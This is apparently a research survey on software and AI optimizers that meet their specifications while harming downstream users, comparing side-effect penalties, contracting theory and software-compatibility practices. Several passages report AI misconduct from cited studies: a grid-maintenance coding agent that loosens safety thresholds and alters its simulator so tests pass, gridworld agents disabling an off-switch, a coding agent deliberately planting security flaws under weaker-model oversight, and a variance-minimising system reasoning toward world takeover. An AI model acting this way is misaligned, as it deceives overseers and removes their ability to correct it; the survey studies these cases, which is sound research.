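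Cross and colleagues prove that bad proxies exist, but not that anyone is likely to choose one. They suggest designs that optimize less aggressively, such as quantilizers, which choose from the best-scoring few percent of options instead of always taking the best. Such a design would help a code optimizer if many fast versions of the code left dependent software unharmed and only the very fastest harmed it. It would do little to prevent an accident like Cloudflare's, where the order hardly affected the score.

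### Whether bounded tasks stay bounded

All these results describe an optimizer that maximizes its objective as far as it can. Compilers and sorting routines have narrow jobs, and Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that strong optimization can make narrow systems safer. He expects advanced AI to consist largely of services that each do a particular task, rather than a single agent with broad goals. Optimizing a system for one task removes abilities that the task doesn't need, because they use resources. An efficient translation system, for example, will never plan a route for a vehicle. If a task is limited in space, time and scope, distant effects add nothing to the system's score, so optimization doesn't favor pursuing them.

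Drexler is probably right about what compilers don't do. For example, none has tried to acquire more computers to optimize more code. But his argument requires the objective to penalize both resource use and unintended effects that matter to people, and a contract-bounded optimizer penalizes only resource use, at best. The process that makes Drexler's systems safe is the removal of work that doesn't serve the task, much as designers leave passenger seats out of a race car. When unintended effects aren't penalized, this process can cause the harm. Erasing a key doesn't serve the compiler's task, so an optimizer that penalizes resource use removes that step.

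He also expects unintended and perverse interactions among AI services to be routine. He thinks researchers would learn to handle them through experience, and proposes using models that predict human approval to flag problems. Such a model might well flag the removal of code that erases a key, but it would need information about how glibc reads DNS replies to flag the order of records in one.

An Alignment Forum post, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, raises a different problem with bounded goals. Suppose an AI system should produce exactly 15 widgets, and its score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number it produces. Its expected score is then

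−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)².

A system that averages exactly 15 widgets with a standard deviation of 2 scores −4. Cutting the standard deviation to 0.1 raises the score to −0.01. The system therefore benefits from spare capacity and control over its suppliers, even though it gains nothing from a sixteenth widget. The post extends this reasoning to taking over the world, which requires a very capable system. In a milder software example, a program that must answer every request in 10 milliseconds could reserve memory and processor time in advance, leaving less for everything else on the machine.

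*AGI is likely to be cautious* disputes Russell's original claim, arguing that an optimizer would push the other variables to extremes only if it knew its environment perfectly. Uncertainty can make an optimizer hold back if a mistake would lower its score. But someone optimizing code can measure the speed of each version before choosing one. The main uncertainty is about how the change will affect dependents, which has no effect on the score.

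### Incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, doubt that anyone can write an objective that covers everything. Economists and lawyers concluded long ago that the same is true of contracts between people. The parties can't foresee every situation, covering more of them takes time and money, and some terms can't be enforced because no court could check them. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the objectives people give to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. Software contracts have the same gaps. RFC 1034 and its successors could have specified the order of aliases in one sentence, but trying to fix the running time of every operation on every processor in a C standard would be hopeless.

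The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the rest. Paying teachers by test scores, for example, leads to more test preparation and less teaching of creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. This suggests weakening a code optimizer's reward for speed where nobody can measure how faster code might harm downstream users. One could, for instance, give no credit for making a program faster than its users need.

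Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main proposal starts from a robot that gets a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't mention vases. A person whose contract also didn't mention vases would walk around it, knowing that courts, employers and other people would disapprove of breaking it. Human contracts contain implied terms of this kind, as Meyer also points out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to learn to recognize the norms of whatever community they work in, rather than have particular norms built in, since norms differ from place to place.

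An AI system that could infer an objective's implied terms might avoid much harm, but the Linux disputes show two difficulties. First, the kernel's developers and glibc's maintainers disagreed about what the implied terms were. A system that had learned from the kernel's developers would have kept memcpy tolerant of overlapping copies, while one that had learned from glibc's maintainers could reasonably have made the change. Second, Flash's faulty call was hidden in a closed-source program, unlike the vase, which is in plain view.

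### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the most pessimistic argument. It considers agents that score outcomes by a fixed objective, regardless of how those outcomes come about. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent of this kind causes a catastrophe unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. The paper defines a catastrophe as a result much worse than an agent that knew nothing would have achieved.

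One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective counts power outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. This could cause a catastrophic blackout. A contract checker that the agent couldn't alter would prevent it from rigging the tests, but would prevent it from loosening the thresholds only if the contract fixed them.

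Marklund and colleagues estimate the information a safe objective needs with a bound of the form

bits ≥ D / p.

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a fully informed agent could bring about any one outcome. D depends on how far the safety threshold lies above the value from optimizing an arbitrary objective. They suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would have to describe millions or billions of them because most would turn out to be unattainable.

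The size of the bound depends heavily on the numbers one puts in. With a safety threshold of 0.5 and a value of 0.01 for an arbitrary objective, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is no obstacle at all. (It is only a lower bound, so 290 kilobytes might still not be enough.)

The theorem also assumes that knowing whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and consider groups of similar outcomes that are equally good. They argue that the bound would stay just as large, but they assume that an agent unable to attain one outcome in a group can't attain the others either. That assumption seems too pessimistic for software, where an agent that can't produce one exact sequence of log entries can usually produce another that is just as good.

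They also prove that for any amount of information about people's wishes, however small, some proxy improves on an uninformed agent if the optimization is weak enough. In the speed example, users likewise gain if the optimizer stops anywhere between 6 and 8. They leave open whether their result covers systems that stop learning before anyone uses them. That matters for code, because a model that writes a single patch on request is not obviously pursuing any outcome in the world. The result fits the grid agent much better, because that agent runs the software for years and is held responsible for outages.

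### Whether the optimizer has to know about the people it harms

In the proof of Theorem 1, the robot only needs to find that lowering the missing attributes improves its score. It doesn't need to know that anyone cares about them. Compilers are evidence of this, since they contain no representation of cryptographers or of attackers who measure execution time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call an AI system weakly strategic if its objective merely differs from what people want, so that it may do well at their expense. They reserve "strongly strategic" for systems that might manipulate people or resist correction, and explaining the software cases requires neither behavior.

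Marklund and colleagues do require an agent to have knowledge to cause a catastrophe, though of the environment in general. They argue that an agent acting at random is safe, because it would struggle to get a change accepted, let alone black out a grid. The Cloudflare incident seems to contradict them, since a simple change by people who didn't foresee its effects made network switches around the world restart. Scale partly explains the difference, as the incident was nowhere near a catastrophe in their sense. But the change had also passed Cloudflare's tests, and the company's release system then distributed it. An optimizer needs much less competence of its own to do harm when people trust its output and distribute it automatically.

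Knowing about the dependents would make an optimizer safer only if its objective or instructions gave them some weight. An AI agent that had read glibc's source code could predict that getaddrinfo would skip the address in Cloudflare's new replies. But if its only instructions were to save memory and satisfy RFC 1034, it would have no reason to act on the prediction.

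## Side-effect penalties and whether they would protect downstream users

When nobody can list everything an optimizer should leave alone, its designer can instead penalize it for changing things in general. AI safety researchers have developed such penalties mainly for agents that learn by trial and error in small simulated worlds. The designer still has to decide what to compare the world with and how to measure the difference.

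### The vase and the box

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) also describes the robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box. Subtracting reward for breaking the vase wouldn't stop the robot from shorting out a socket or damaging a wall if that gave it even a tiny advantage, so Amodei and colleagues looked for a general way to discourage such side effects.

Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. This applies even more strongly to software, because downstream programmers have tested their programs against the current version.

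The simplest penalty would be the distance between the world's current and initial states. But an agent with this penalty would try to prevent all change, including changes people make. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had stayed passive. They add that suddenly stopping isn't always passive, such as when the agent is carrying a heavy box. The penalty also depends on how the world is described, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing.

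"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls avoiding side effects a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, since there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. But the two best-known penalties measure changes in what the agent can do and don't account for the people it affects.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide a penalty into a baseline and a measure of deviation from it. At each step the agent receives

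r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b).

Here r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, b is the baseline state, d is the deviation, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent will walk around a vase, because breaking it would save only a few steps. It will still break eggs to make an omelette, because it can't earn that reward any other way.

One could measure deviation by how hard it is to return to the baseline. But any irreversible action brings this measure to its maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead measures how much harder it has become to reach each possible state:

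d(s; b) = (1/n) · Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over all n states x. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s, meaning the highest expected value of γᴺ the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps it needs and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.97, and an unreachable state has a reachability of 0. Taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses of reachability count. With γ = 1, delays don't matter and the agent is penalized only for irreversible losses.

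This measure penalizes breaking two vases more than breaking one, but the penalty soon levels off. In a world that consists only of vases, each intact or broken, and with γ = 1, breaking one vase makes half of all states unreachable, and breaking k vases gives a penalty of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The penalty is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten, so breaking a hundred instead of ten adds almost nothing to it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which requires someone to know which states those are.

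### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the assumption that designers will get an objective wrong and correct it later. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, they can fix its objective. If it breaks an expensive machine, the correction comes too late. They therefore want the agent to remain able to pursue the correct objective, whatever that is. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), approximates this by penalizing changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals:

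Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

R is the reward for the actual task, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards discounted by γ. Dividing by Scale makes the penalty a share of what the agent could achieve anyway, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

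The auxiliary goals can be random. Breaking a machine interferes with many goals at once, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one. In one test, five random goals were enough. Turner later formalized the problem in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) as a game in which the agent learns its true objective only after it has begun to act.

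Unlike relative reachability, AUP also penalizes gains in ability. An agent about to be switched off could become better able to achieve almost any goal by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would allow this.

### Five gridworlds

In 2019, Turner and colleagues compared the two methods in gridworlds, where an agent moves one square at a time. Each test had one side effect that wasn't part of the task reward.

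| Test | What the agent should not do | AUP | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Push a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Damage | Bump into a person walking back and forth | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Correction | Disable its off-switch | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| Offset | Rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back | Passed | Failed | Passed |
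| Interference | Stop a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Relative reachability failed Correction because disabling the switch doesn't make any state harder for the agent to reach. It failed Offset because its baseline was the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, where the vase falls off the belt and breaks. After rescuing the vase and collecting the reward, the agent was penalized for as long as the vase stayed intact, so it put the vase back on the belt. AUP penalizes the rescue only once because it compares each action with doing nothing at that moment (the stepwise inaction baseline).

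Turner and colleagues then changed AUP one design choice at a time. It failed Offset with the never-acted baseline, and Correction when they counted only losses. With the starting state as the baseline, it failed both Correction and Interference. In Interference, the agent blocked the pallet because the pallet's own movement counted as change. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and also counted gains. Krakovna and colleagues adopted the stepwise baseline in a revised version of their paper, and their agent left the vase alone.

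The comparison therefore mostly tests the choice of baseline and whether gains count toward the penalty. It provides little evidence on whether penalties based on goals work better than those based on states. AUP also planned ahead using a perfect model of each gridworld, and a version without one failed the Correction gridworld.

### SafeLife and language-model agents

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test, *SafeLife 1.0*, from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. An agent might earn reward for creating gray cells in marked places, and can destroy patterns of green cells while doing so. Ordinary agents performed well but caused large side effects.

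In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) on four tasks, using only one auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from randomly collected observations. In three tasks, the world was static unless the agent disturbed it, and AUP agents caused 28, 63 and about 75 percent of the side effects of agents trained without a penalty. In the fourth, where new cells kept appearing on their own, AUP agents caused 39 percent of the side effects and earned 11 percent more reward. When the researchers set the penalty weight, λ, too high, the agent stopped moving.

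They also tried a crude penalty on the number of cells that differed from their starting state. It prevented more side effects than AUP in two of the static tasks, though its agents earned less reward. In the task with new cells, agents with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

Researchers working on language-model agents have mostly measured side effects in tests or blocked risky actions from outside the agent, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agent did something unauthorized, such as changing the wrong item, in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Unauthorized actions were most common when requests were ambiguous, at 38.8 percent. The benchmark checks the agent's actions against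 each task's rules about what it may do, so, like a contract check, it can't detect harm from an action that the rules allow.

### Applying the penalties to the DNS change

Suppose an AI agent had made Cloudflare's change to the order of DNS records, which saved memory but left some clients unable to find addresses. Using invented numbers, suppose one client in ten reads replies in sequence. The agent can put the aliases last, for a reward of 0.010, insert them at the front of the existing list, for a reward of 0.009, or leave the code alone, for a reward of 0. Sparing the clients therefore reduces the highest reward the agent can get by Δ = 0.001.

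Suppose the state of the world is the version in use, and the agent can switch versions in one step. With γ = 1, relative reachability penalizes neither change, because the agent can always go back. With γ = 0.99, it gives both changes the same penalty of about 0.003. The agent will then put the aliases last if β is low and do nothing if β is high, so no value of β makes it choose the harmless improvement.

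AUP does no better if its auxiliary goals concern only the resolver's speed and memory. Suppose the designer happened to include the ideal goal, whose reward at each step is the share of clients that find their addresses. With γ = 0.996, as in the gridworlds, doing nothing has a value of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Putting the aliases last loses 0.1 in the first step. Q is calculated as if the agent then does whatever is best for this goal, which means restoring the old order immediately, so the total is 249.9. With λ = 0.67, also as in the gridworlds, the penalty is 0.67 × 0.1/250, or about 0.0003. This is less than Δ, so the agent still puts the aliases last. It would choose the harmless version only if more than 37 percent of clients read in sequence.

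The penalty is so small because AUP measures what the agent could still do for the clients, which includes restoring the old order. The agent doesn't plan to restore it, because its objective gives it a reason to keep the new one, and the clients can't restore the old order themselves.

Measuring side effects by the agent's own abilities makes sense if the same agent will do the later work. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues that side effects matter because people may want the agent to perform other tasks in the same environment. But downstream users have tasks of their own. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call measures such as AUP and relative reachability "indexical" because they define impact by what the agent itself can attain. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) also notes that AUP protects a single agent's options, and proposes studying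 a supervisor's ability to intervene in dependencies across agents.

Helping one party can reduce what another can do. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated assistants that worked for one user while a bystander shared the space. The assistant reduced the bystander's control over the environment in 27 to 96 percent of randomly generated gridworlds, depending on the assistant's objective and capability.

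### Agents that count other people's returns

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, put other people into the reward directly. When their agent finishes its task and leaves the world in state s′, it receives

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′).

The first term is the agent's own reward, r₁. Each value function V gives the return that others can expect starting from s′. The agent doesn't know which V is correct, so it weights each by its probability P(V). The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent's own reward and the others' returns count.

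In one of their experiments, two agents act at the same time and need the same key to make a box. A related formula adds α₂ times the second agent's reward to the first agent's own. If α₂ is below about 0.011, the first agent leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second scores −123. If α₂ is between that value and 1, the first agent returns the key, which lowers its score by 1 point to −25 and raises the second agent's by 90 points to −33. If α₂ is above 1, the first agent waits for the second to finish, which swaps their scores but leaves the total unchanged.

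In the DNS example, let V be the share of clients that can find addresses, and set α₁, α₂ and γ to 1. The scores are:

| Version | Reward for memory | AUP with the ideal goal | Considerate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliases last | 0.0100 | 0.0097 | 0.910 |
| Aliases inserted in front | 0.0090 | 0.0090 | 1.009 |
| Unchanged | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

The considerate agent saves nearly as much memory without breaking any client's lookups. It prefers the harmless improvement whenever α₂ times the expected share of harmed clients exceeds Δ.

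Alamdari and colleagues mention observation, simulation and crowdsourcing as possible ways for an agent to get realistic value functions, but leave the question open. A resolver can observe clients' queries, but not what they do with the answers. An agent could read glibc's source code, but probably not the firmware of a Cisco switch. If the agent assumed that every client could read the records in any order, putting the aliases last would score 1.010, the best of the three.

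*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) suggests that an agent could project its own rewards onto others. That approach would fail in the same way if the agent's own code could read DNS replies in any order.

When Δ is small, however, the agent needs very little information and doesn't have to know which clients are at risk. In this example, a 1 percent chance that a tenth of clients read in sequence makes the two versions equal, and an agent with any stronger suspicion should choose the harmless one. For a change like ext4's delayed allocation, where sparing every dependent user would have required a large sacrifice, the agent would need a much better estimate of how many people were at risk and how badly they could be hurt.

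Alamdari and colleagues also propose a formulation that considers only the worst-off possible party. Hyrum's law makes this useless for widely used software. For every version of the software, including the current one, we can imagine a client that fails, so all three options have the same worst case and the choice depends only on the memory saved. Another formulation counts only losses relative to the initial state, so it ignores clients that already fail and considers only those that work with the current version, which are the only ones a change can harm.

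### The previous release as a baseline

In the gridworlds, a simulator had to compute what would have happened without the agent. Software has a more convenient baseline, the previous release, which developers can run beside the new version on the same inputs. Unlike the pallet or the new cells in SafeLife, it doesn't change by itself. It also doesn't have to be good. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, side-effects research uses a baseline to measure change, not to set a standard of performance.

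Choosing what to compare is harder. The penalty has to leave out whatever the optimizer is supposed to improve. A strict penalty on every observable change would forbid all optimization, because running time and memory use are observable. AUP's penalty on gains has a similar flaw here, since a faster library makes many goals easier to achieve.

Suppose the penalty counts every difference in output but ignores time and memory. It would have flagged the change in DNS record order, chardet's new encoding names and the new order of ties in `std::sort`. It would also have flagged chardet's improved guesses. It would have missed the secret-dependent branch in Kyber, which affected only timing, and the ext4 change, whose effect appeared only after a crash.

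The size of a difference is a poor guide to its harm. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of its waste. The system may choose a process that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Similarly, a penalty that counts changed characters would be far larger for a thousand reworded log messages than for one misplaced alias, even if the alias did more harm.

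Somebody therefore has to choose which differences count. This is part of writing a contract, but an easier part. Cloudflare could have recorded that the order of aliases had changed without deciding which order RFC 1034 required.

Lindner and colleagues also warn that doing nothing isn't always safe. For an agent driving on a highway, a do-nothing baseline means that it stops steering and crashes. Keeping the previous release can also be dangerous, for example if attackers have begun to exploit a security flaw in it. A penalty for departing from that release would then discourage fixing the flaw.

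Developers must also choose how far back to set the baseline. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door and gets no credit for closing it. Chardet's developers were in a similar position when they restored the old encoding names in version 7.1.0, which added a change relative to 7.0.0 but removed one relative to version 5.

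An older baseline is better for undoing a recent mistake, but it becomes less suitable as people adapt. Naiff and Goel point out that reversing an old change can cause severe harm if others have since made decisions based on it. But comparing each release only with the one before it can let small losses add up. If a rule allowed each release to be 5 percent slower, a program could be 63 percent slower after ten releases.

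### Adjusting the penalty to observed harm

The penalty's weight is hard to set in advance. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range between causing harm and doing nothing may be so narrow that a designer who lowers the weight in steps misses it.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace AUP's fixed weight with one that changes after every decision. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

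U(s, a) − λₜ · Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

U is the agent's own score for an action, and a₀ is a baseline action assumed to be harmless. Each qᵢ is the score from an overseer, which can be another AI model or any other test that produces a number. After decision t, the weight becomes

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η · (ℓₜ − α),

where ℓₜ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, α is the target for average harm, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, a fully harmful decision raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 harmless decisions to cancel one harmful one.

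They prove that, after decisions 0 to t, average harm is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1).

Here λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough that the agent always chooses the baseline. For example, if λ̄ = 3, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.3, the bound after 100 decisions is α plus 0.11. The bound holds for any sequence of situations.

The test used 300 programming tasks and a coding agent that sometimes deliberately put a security flaw in its most thorough patch. Copies of a weaker model acted as overseers. The method selected a flawed patch in 1.3, 5.0, 9.7 and 17.0 percent of tasks when the target was 1, 5, 10 and 20 percent, respectively. At the 5 percent target, the penalty reduced the share of tasks solved from 29.0 to 14.3 percent. Always choosing the baseline patch solved 12.0 percent.

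For a library, keeping the previous release could serve as a₀, since it does no new harm to programs that already work with it. But the guarantee requires at least one overseer to score every other option differently from the baseline. If none of them checks the order of DNS records, the penalty for changing it could be zero, and raising λ would then have no effect.

The method also requires feedback about harm. Overman and Bayati show that delaying this feedback by up to D decisions adds only D/(t + 1) to the bound. Unreported harm is a more serious problem than delay. If dependents report half of the harm they suffer, the method can hold reported harm at 5 percent while actual harm is 10 percent. Overman and Bayati also consider the method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls an average.

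## Who pays for a contract-correct change, and ways to move the cost

A side-effect penalty works much like a pollution tax, because it makes whoever causes the harm account for it. Economists traditionally recommended taxes or liability for externalities. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that such harm is reciprocal. Stopping a factory's smoke protects the neighbours but harms the factory, so the choice is which harm to avoid. In software, an optimizer forces dependents to make repairs, but dependents who rely on accidental behaviour of the old version can also keep everyone else from getting a better one.

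### Cattle, crops and the cost of a bargain

Coase's main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's land and eat the crops:

| Steers | Crop loss per year | Loss from the last steer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 |
| 4 | $10 | $4 |

If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, a third steer costs him an extra $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep only two, so keeping the third means giving up that money. The third steer costs him $3 either way, so he keeps the same herd. The law affects who is richer, but not how much meat and grain the two produce.

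This assumes that bargaining is free. In practice, people have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, and check that the other side keeps its word. If that costs more than the bargain is worth, the initial legal rule tends to stay in place. Bargaining is especially hard for software maintainers because they don't know who most of their dependents are, and the dependents often don't know what they rely on. A community's default rule about who adapts to whom therefore matters a great deal.

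Coase also considered a single firm that owns both the land and the herd and settles the matter by administrative decision. Google was in that position when it replaced `std::sort`. Other options are government regulation and doing nothing, which is sometimes best because every remedy has its own costs.

### The two sides

Coase also discusses a confectioner whose noisy machinery became a legal nuisance only when a doctor built a consulting room beside it. The court sided with the doctor. A maintainer whose library has always met its contract may feel much like the confectioner when a downstream user complains about a change.

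The best argument for maintainers is that preserving every accidental behavior somebody relies on would let any one user block improvements for everyone else. Programmers who read the contract and kept to it get slower software for the sake of those who didn't. Their loss is easy to overlook because people rarely file bug reports about speed-ups they never received. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, also have to keep the old code working. One developer told Bogart, Kästner and colleagues (2016), in *How to Break an API*, that at one point almost half of a project's methods were obsolete ones kept for old users.

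Dependents can answer that only the maintainer knows a change is coming. If a maintainer spends one hour keeping an old error message so that 2,000 dependents don't each spend half an hour finding and repairing a break, that saves 999 hours of work overall. Some dependents, like the Flash users who had no source code, can't make the repair at all. People who have had a bad upgrade may also stop upgrading, which leaves them with security holes that the maintainers have already fixed.

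Which argument is stronger depends on Δ, the performance given up to spare dependents. The maintainers' argument is weak when Δ is close to zero, as it probably was for Cloudflare's record order. It is much stronger for the order of ties in `std::sort`, where Δ was large.

### Eclipse, CRAN and npm

Bogart and colleagues interviewed 28 developers from three communities that divide the burden of a change differently: Eclipse, a programming environment built from plugins; CRAN, which distributes packages for the statistics language R; and npm, which distributes JavaScript packages.

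| | Eclipse | CRAN | npm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a breaking change, a maintainer should | find a way to avoid it | warn the authors of affected packages | raise the major version number |
| Dependents have to adapt | rarely | within a few weeks | when they choose to upgrade |
| Main drawback | old interfaces pile up | short deadlines | dependents may stay on old versions |

Eclipse's developers add new interfaces beside the old ones, with names like `IDetailPane2` and `IDetailPane3`. One method remained more than 11 years after they declared it obsolete. Businesses that sell Eclipse plugins benefit from this and fund much of the work. But several interviewees thought that having to preserve old interfaces made it harder to attract new developers.

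CRAN wants the newest versions of all its packages to work together. When a maintainer submits a new version, CRAN runs the tests of every CRAN package that depends on it. If a package fails its tests, the maintainer has to alert its author first, and CRAN may archive the package if the author doesn't respond in time. One author said that a deadline of two weeks or a month was difficult because he tried to concentrate on one project at a time.

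On npm, one program can use two versions of the same package at once, so a breaking change doesn't force anyone to adapt immediately. This makes maintainers more willing to experiment. Of the 100 most-starred packages, 24 had updated an old version at least once after releasing a newer one.

Bogart and colleagues attribute these differences largely to what each community values. Wilson (2022), in *When and How to Make Breaking Changes*, reviews their follow-up study, which also emphasizes peer pressure, policies and tools. The interviews don't show which arrangement has the lowest total cost. They do show that a rule for declared breaks gives only partial protection, because developers can't warn users about breaks they don't know they are making. One R developer rewrote a standard text-processing function and discovered that some users had depended on bugs that his tests didn't cover.

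### Linux and Go

The Linux kernel project leaves nearly all the work of dealing with such a change to its own developers. *Reporting regressions*, in the kernel documentation, defines a regression as a case where something that ran fine on one kernel runs worse, or not at all, on a newer one with a similar configuration. Whoever caused the regression must fix it, even if the contract allowed the change. *Handling regressions*, in the same documentation, quotes Torvalds calling it irrelevant that a manual page had described the old behaviour as broken.

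In September 2019, Torvalds applied this rule to an ext4 optimization that "wasn't actually buggy". The change made disk access more efficient. With less disk activity during startup, the kernel collected randomness more slowly, and one user's machine got stuck while a program waited for more. The underlying fault was elsewhere and predated the change, but Torvalds reverted the optimization just before the release.

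The rule has limits. Torvalds concedes that nobody could change anything if it covered all behaviour, so it covers only what users notice in practical use. A slowdown of 5 percent in a narrow benchmark usually doesn't count. Unavoidable security fixes are exempt, as are some regressions that nobody reports until years later, when other people have come to rely on the new behaviour. Developers can also add a risky feature as an option that is off by default. They change the kernel's internal interfaces all the time, but whoever changes one must also repair all the kernel code that used it.

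Because the rule depends on complaints, it offers little protection against harm that nobody reports. Torvalds compares a regression that nobody notices to a tree falling in a forest that nobody hears. An npm developer made the same comparison to Bogart and colleagues to explain why he wasn't troubled by users who suffered without contacting him. The two treat users very differently, but neither would hear about a cryptographic key that leaks through timing. People who do complain may have to help with the diagnosis, because developers often can't reproduce the problem and ask the reporter to find the change that caused it.

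Go's 2012 compatibility promise says that programs written to the Go 1 specification should keep compiling and running, but that programs that depend on unspecified behaviour may break. In practice, Go's developers have gone further than the promise requires. They want new releases to be "boring", as Go's blog puts it, and since version 1.21 they have extended a system of settings that switch off individual changes. The proposal for this system mentions new sorting algorithms and bug fixes as changes that can break existing code.

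The Go version named in a project's files determines its default settings, so an old program keeps the old behaviour even when somebody rebuilds it with a new compiler. glibc's symbol versioning couldn't achieve this for memcpy. For example, since Go 1.23, the file-serving functions remove headers that describe the file, such as the one for compression, when they report an error. Applied Go's *Go Tip Of The Week* explains that this can break code that compresses outgoing replies, and that one setting restores the old behaviour.

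Maintainers have to keep and test both versions for as long as a setting exists, and the Go project promises to keep most settings for at least two years. The method works only for changes that somebody recognized as risky.

### Error messages in Go and Node.js

Go's developers froze the error text "http: request body too large" because of Hyrum's law. In 2014, five years before sslavic asked for a distinct error type, another user had already complained that programs couldn't properly detect this error.

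Go added the type in 2022, but dependents were slow to adopt it. In a 2024 discussion on Hacker News, a commenter pointed out that Grafana, a widely used monitoring tool, was still comparing the text. The web server Caddy did the same until late 2024, when its developers switched to the type in Caddy's *requestbody*. Even a stable replacement needs some care. The developers' first attempt checked the type directly, which fails if other code has wrapped the error inside another one, so they then used a function that also checks wrapped errors.

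Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, had the same problem on a larger scale. Many of its errors differed only in their wording, so the maintainers treated a change to an error message as a breaking change. Even a correction to a confusing sentence had to wait for a major release. In 2017, with version 8, they began giving each error a permanent code. A program can now use the second of these tests instead of the first:

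```js
if (err.message === 'Path must be a string') { /* ... */ }
if (err.code === 'ERR_INVALID_ARG_TYPE') { /* ... */ }
```

People read the error message for an explanation, while programs relied on its exact wording to identify the error. Once programs could check error codes instead, maintainers could improve the wording in an ordinary release. Maintainers still had to assign codes to hundreds of errors, and programs that still compared messages were no longer protected from wording changes.

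Go now also has a separate handle for programs, but its old text remains frozen. This is probably because Go has stayed on version 1 since 2012, whereas Node.js regularly publishes major releases in which it can make breaking changes. A new handle lets dependents stop relying on the text, but someone still has to decide when to stop protecting those who haven't switched. There is little reason to hurry with this message, because the old wording is clear.

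### Varying what nobody should rely on

Maintainers can also keep people from relying on accidental behavior by making it unreliable. MaskRay's *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* surveys how the compiler project does this to its own code. Besides shuffling lists before sorting them, LLVM can vary its hash values between runs, go through hash tables backwards, and make its linker place parts of a program in a different order. The backwards option led to at least three fixes in 2026.

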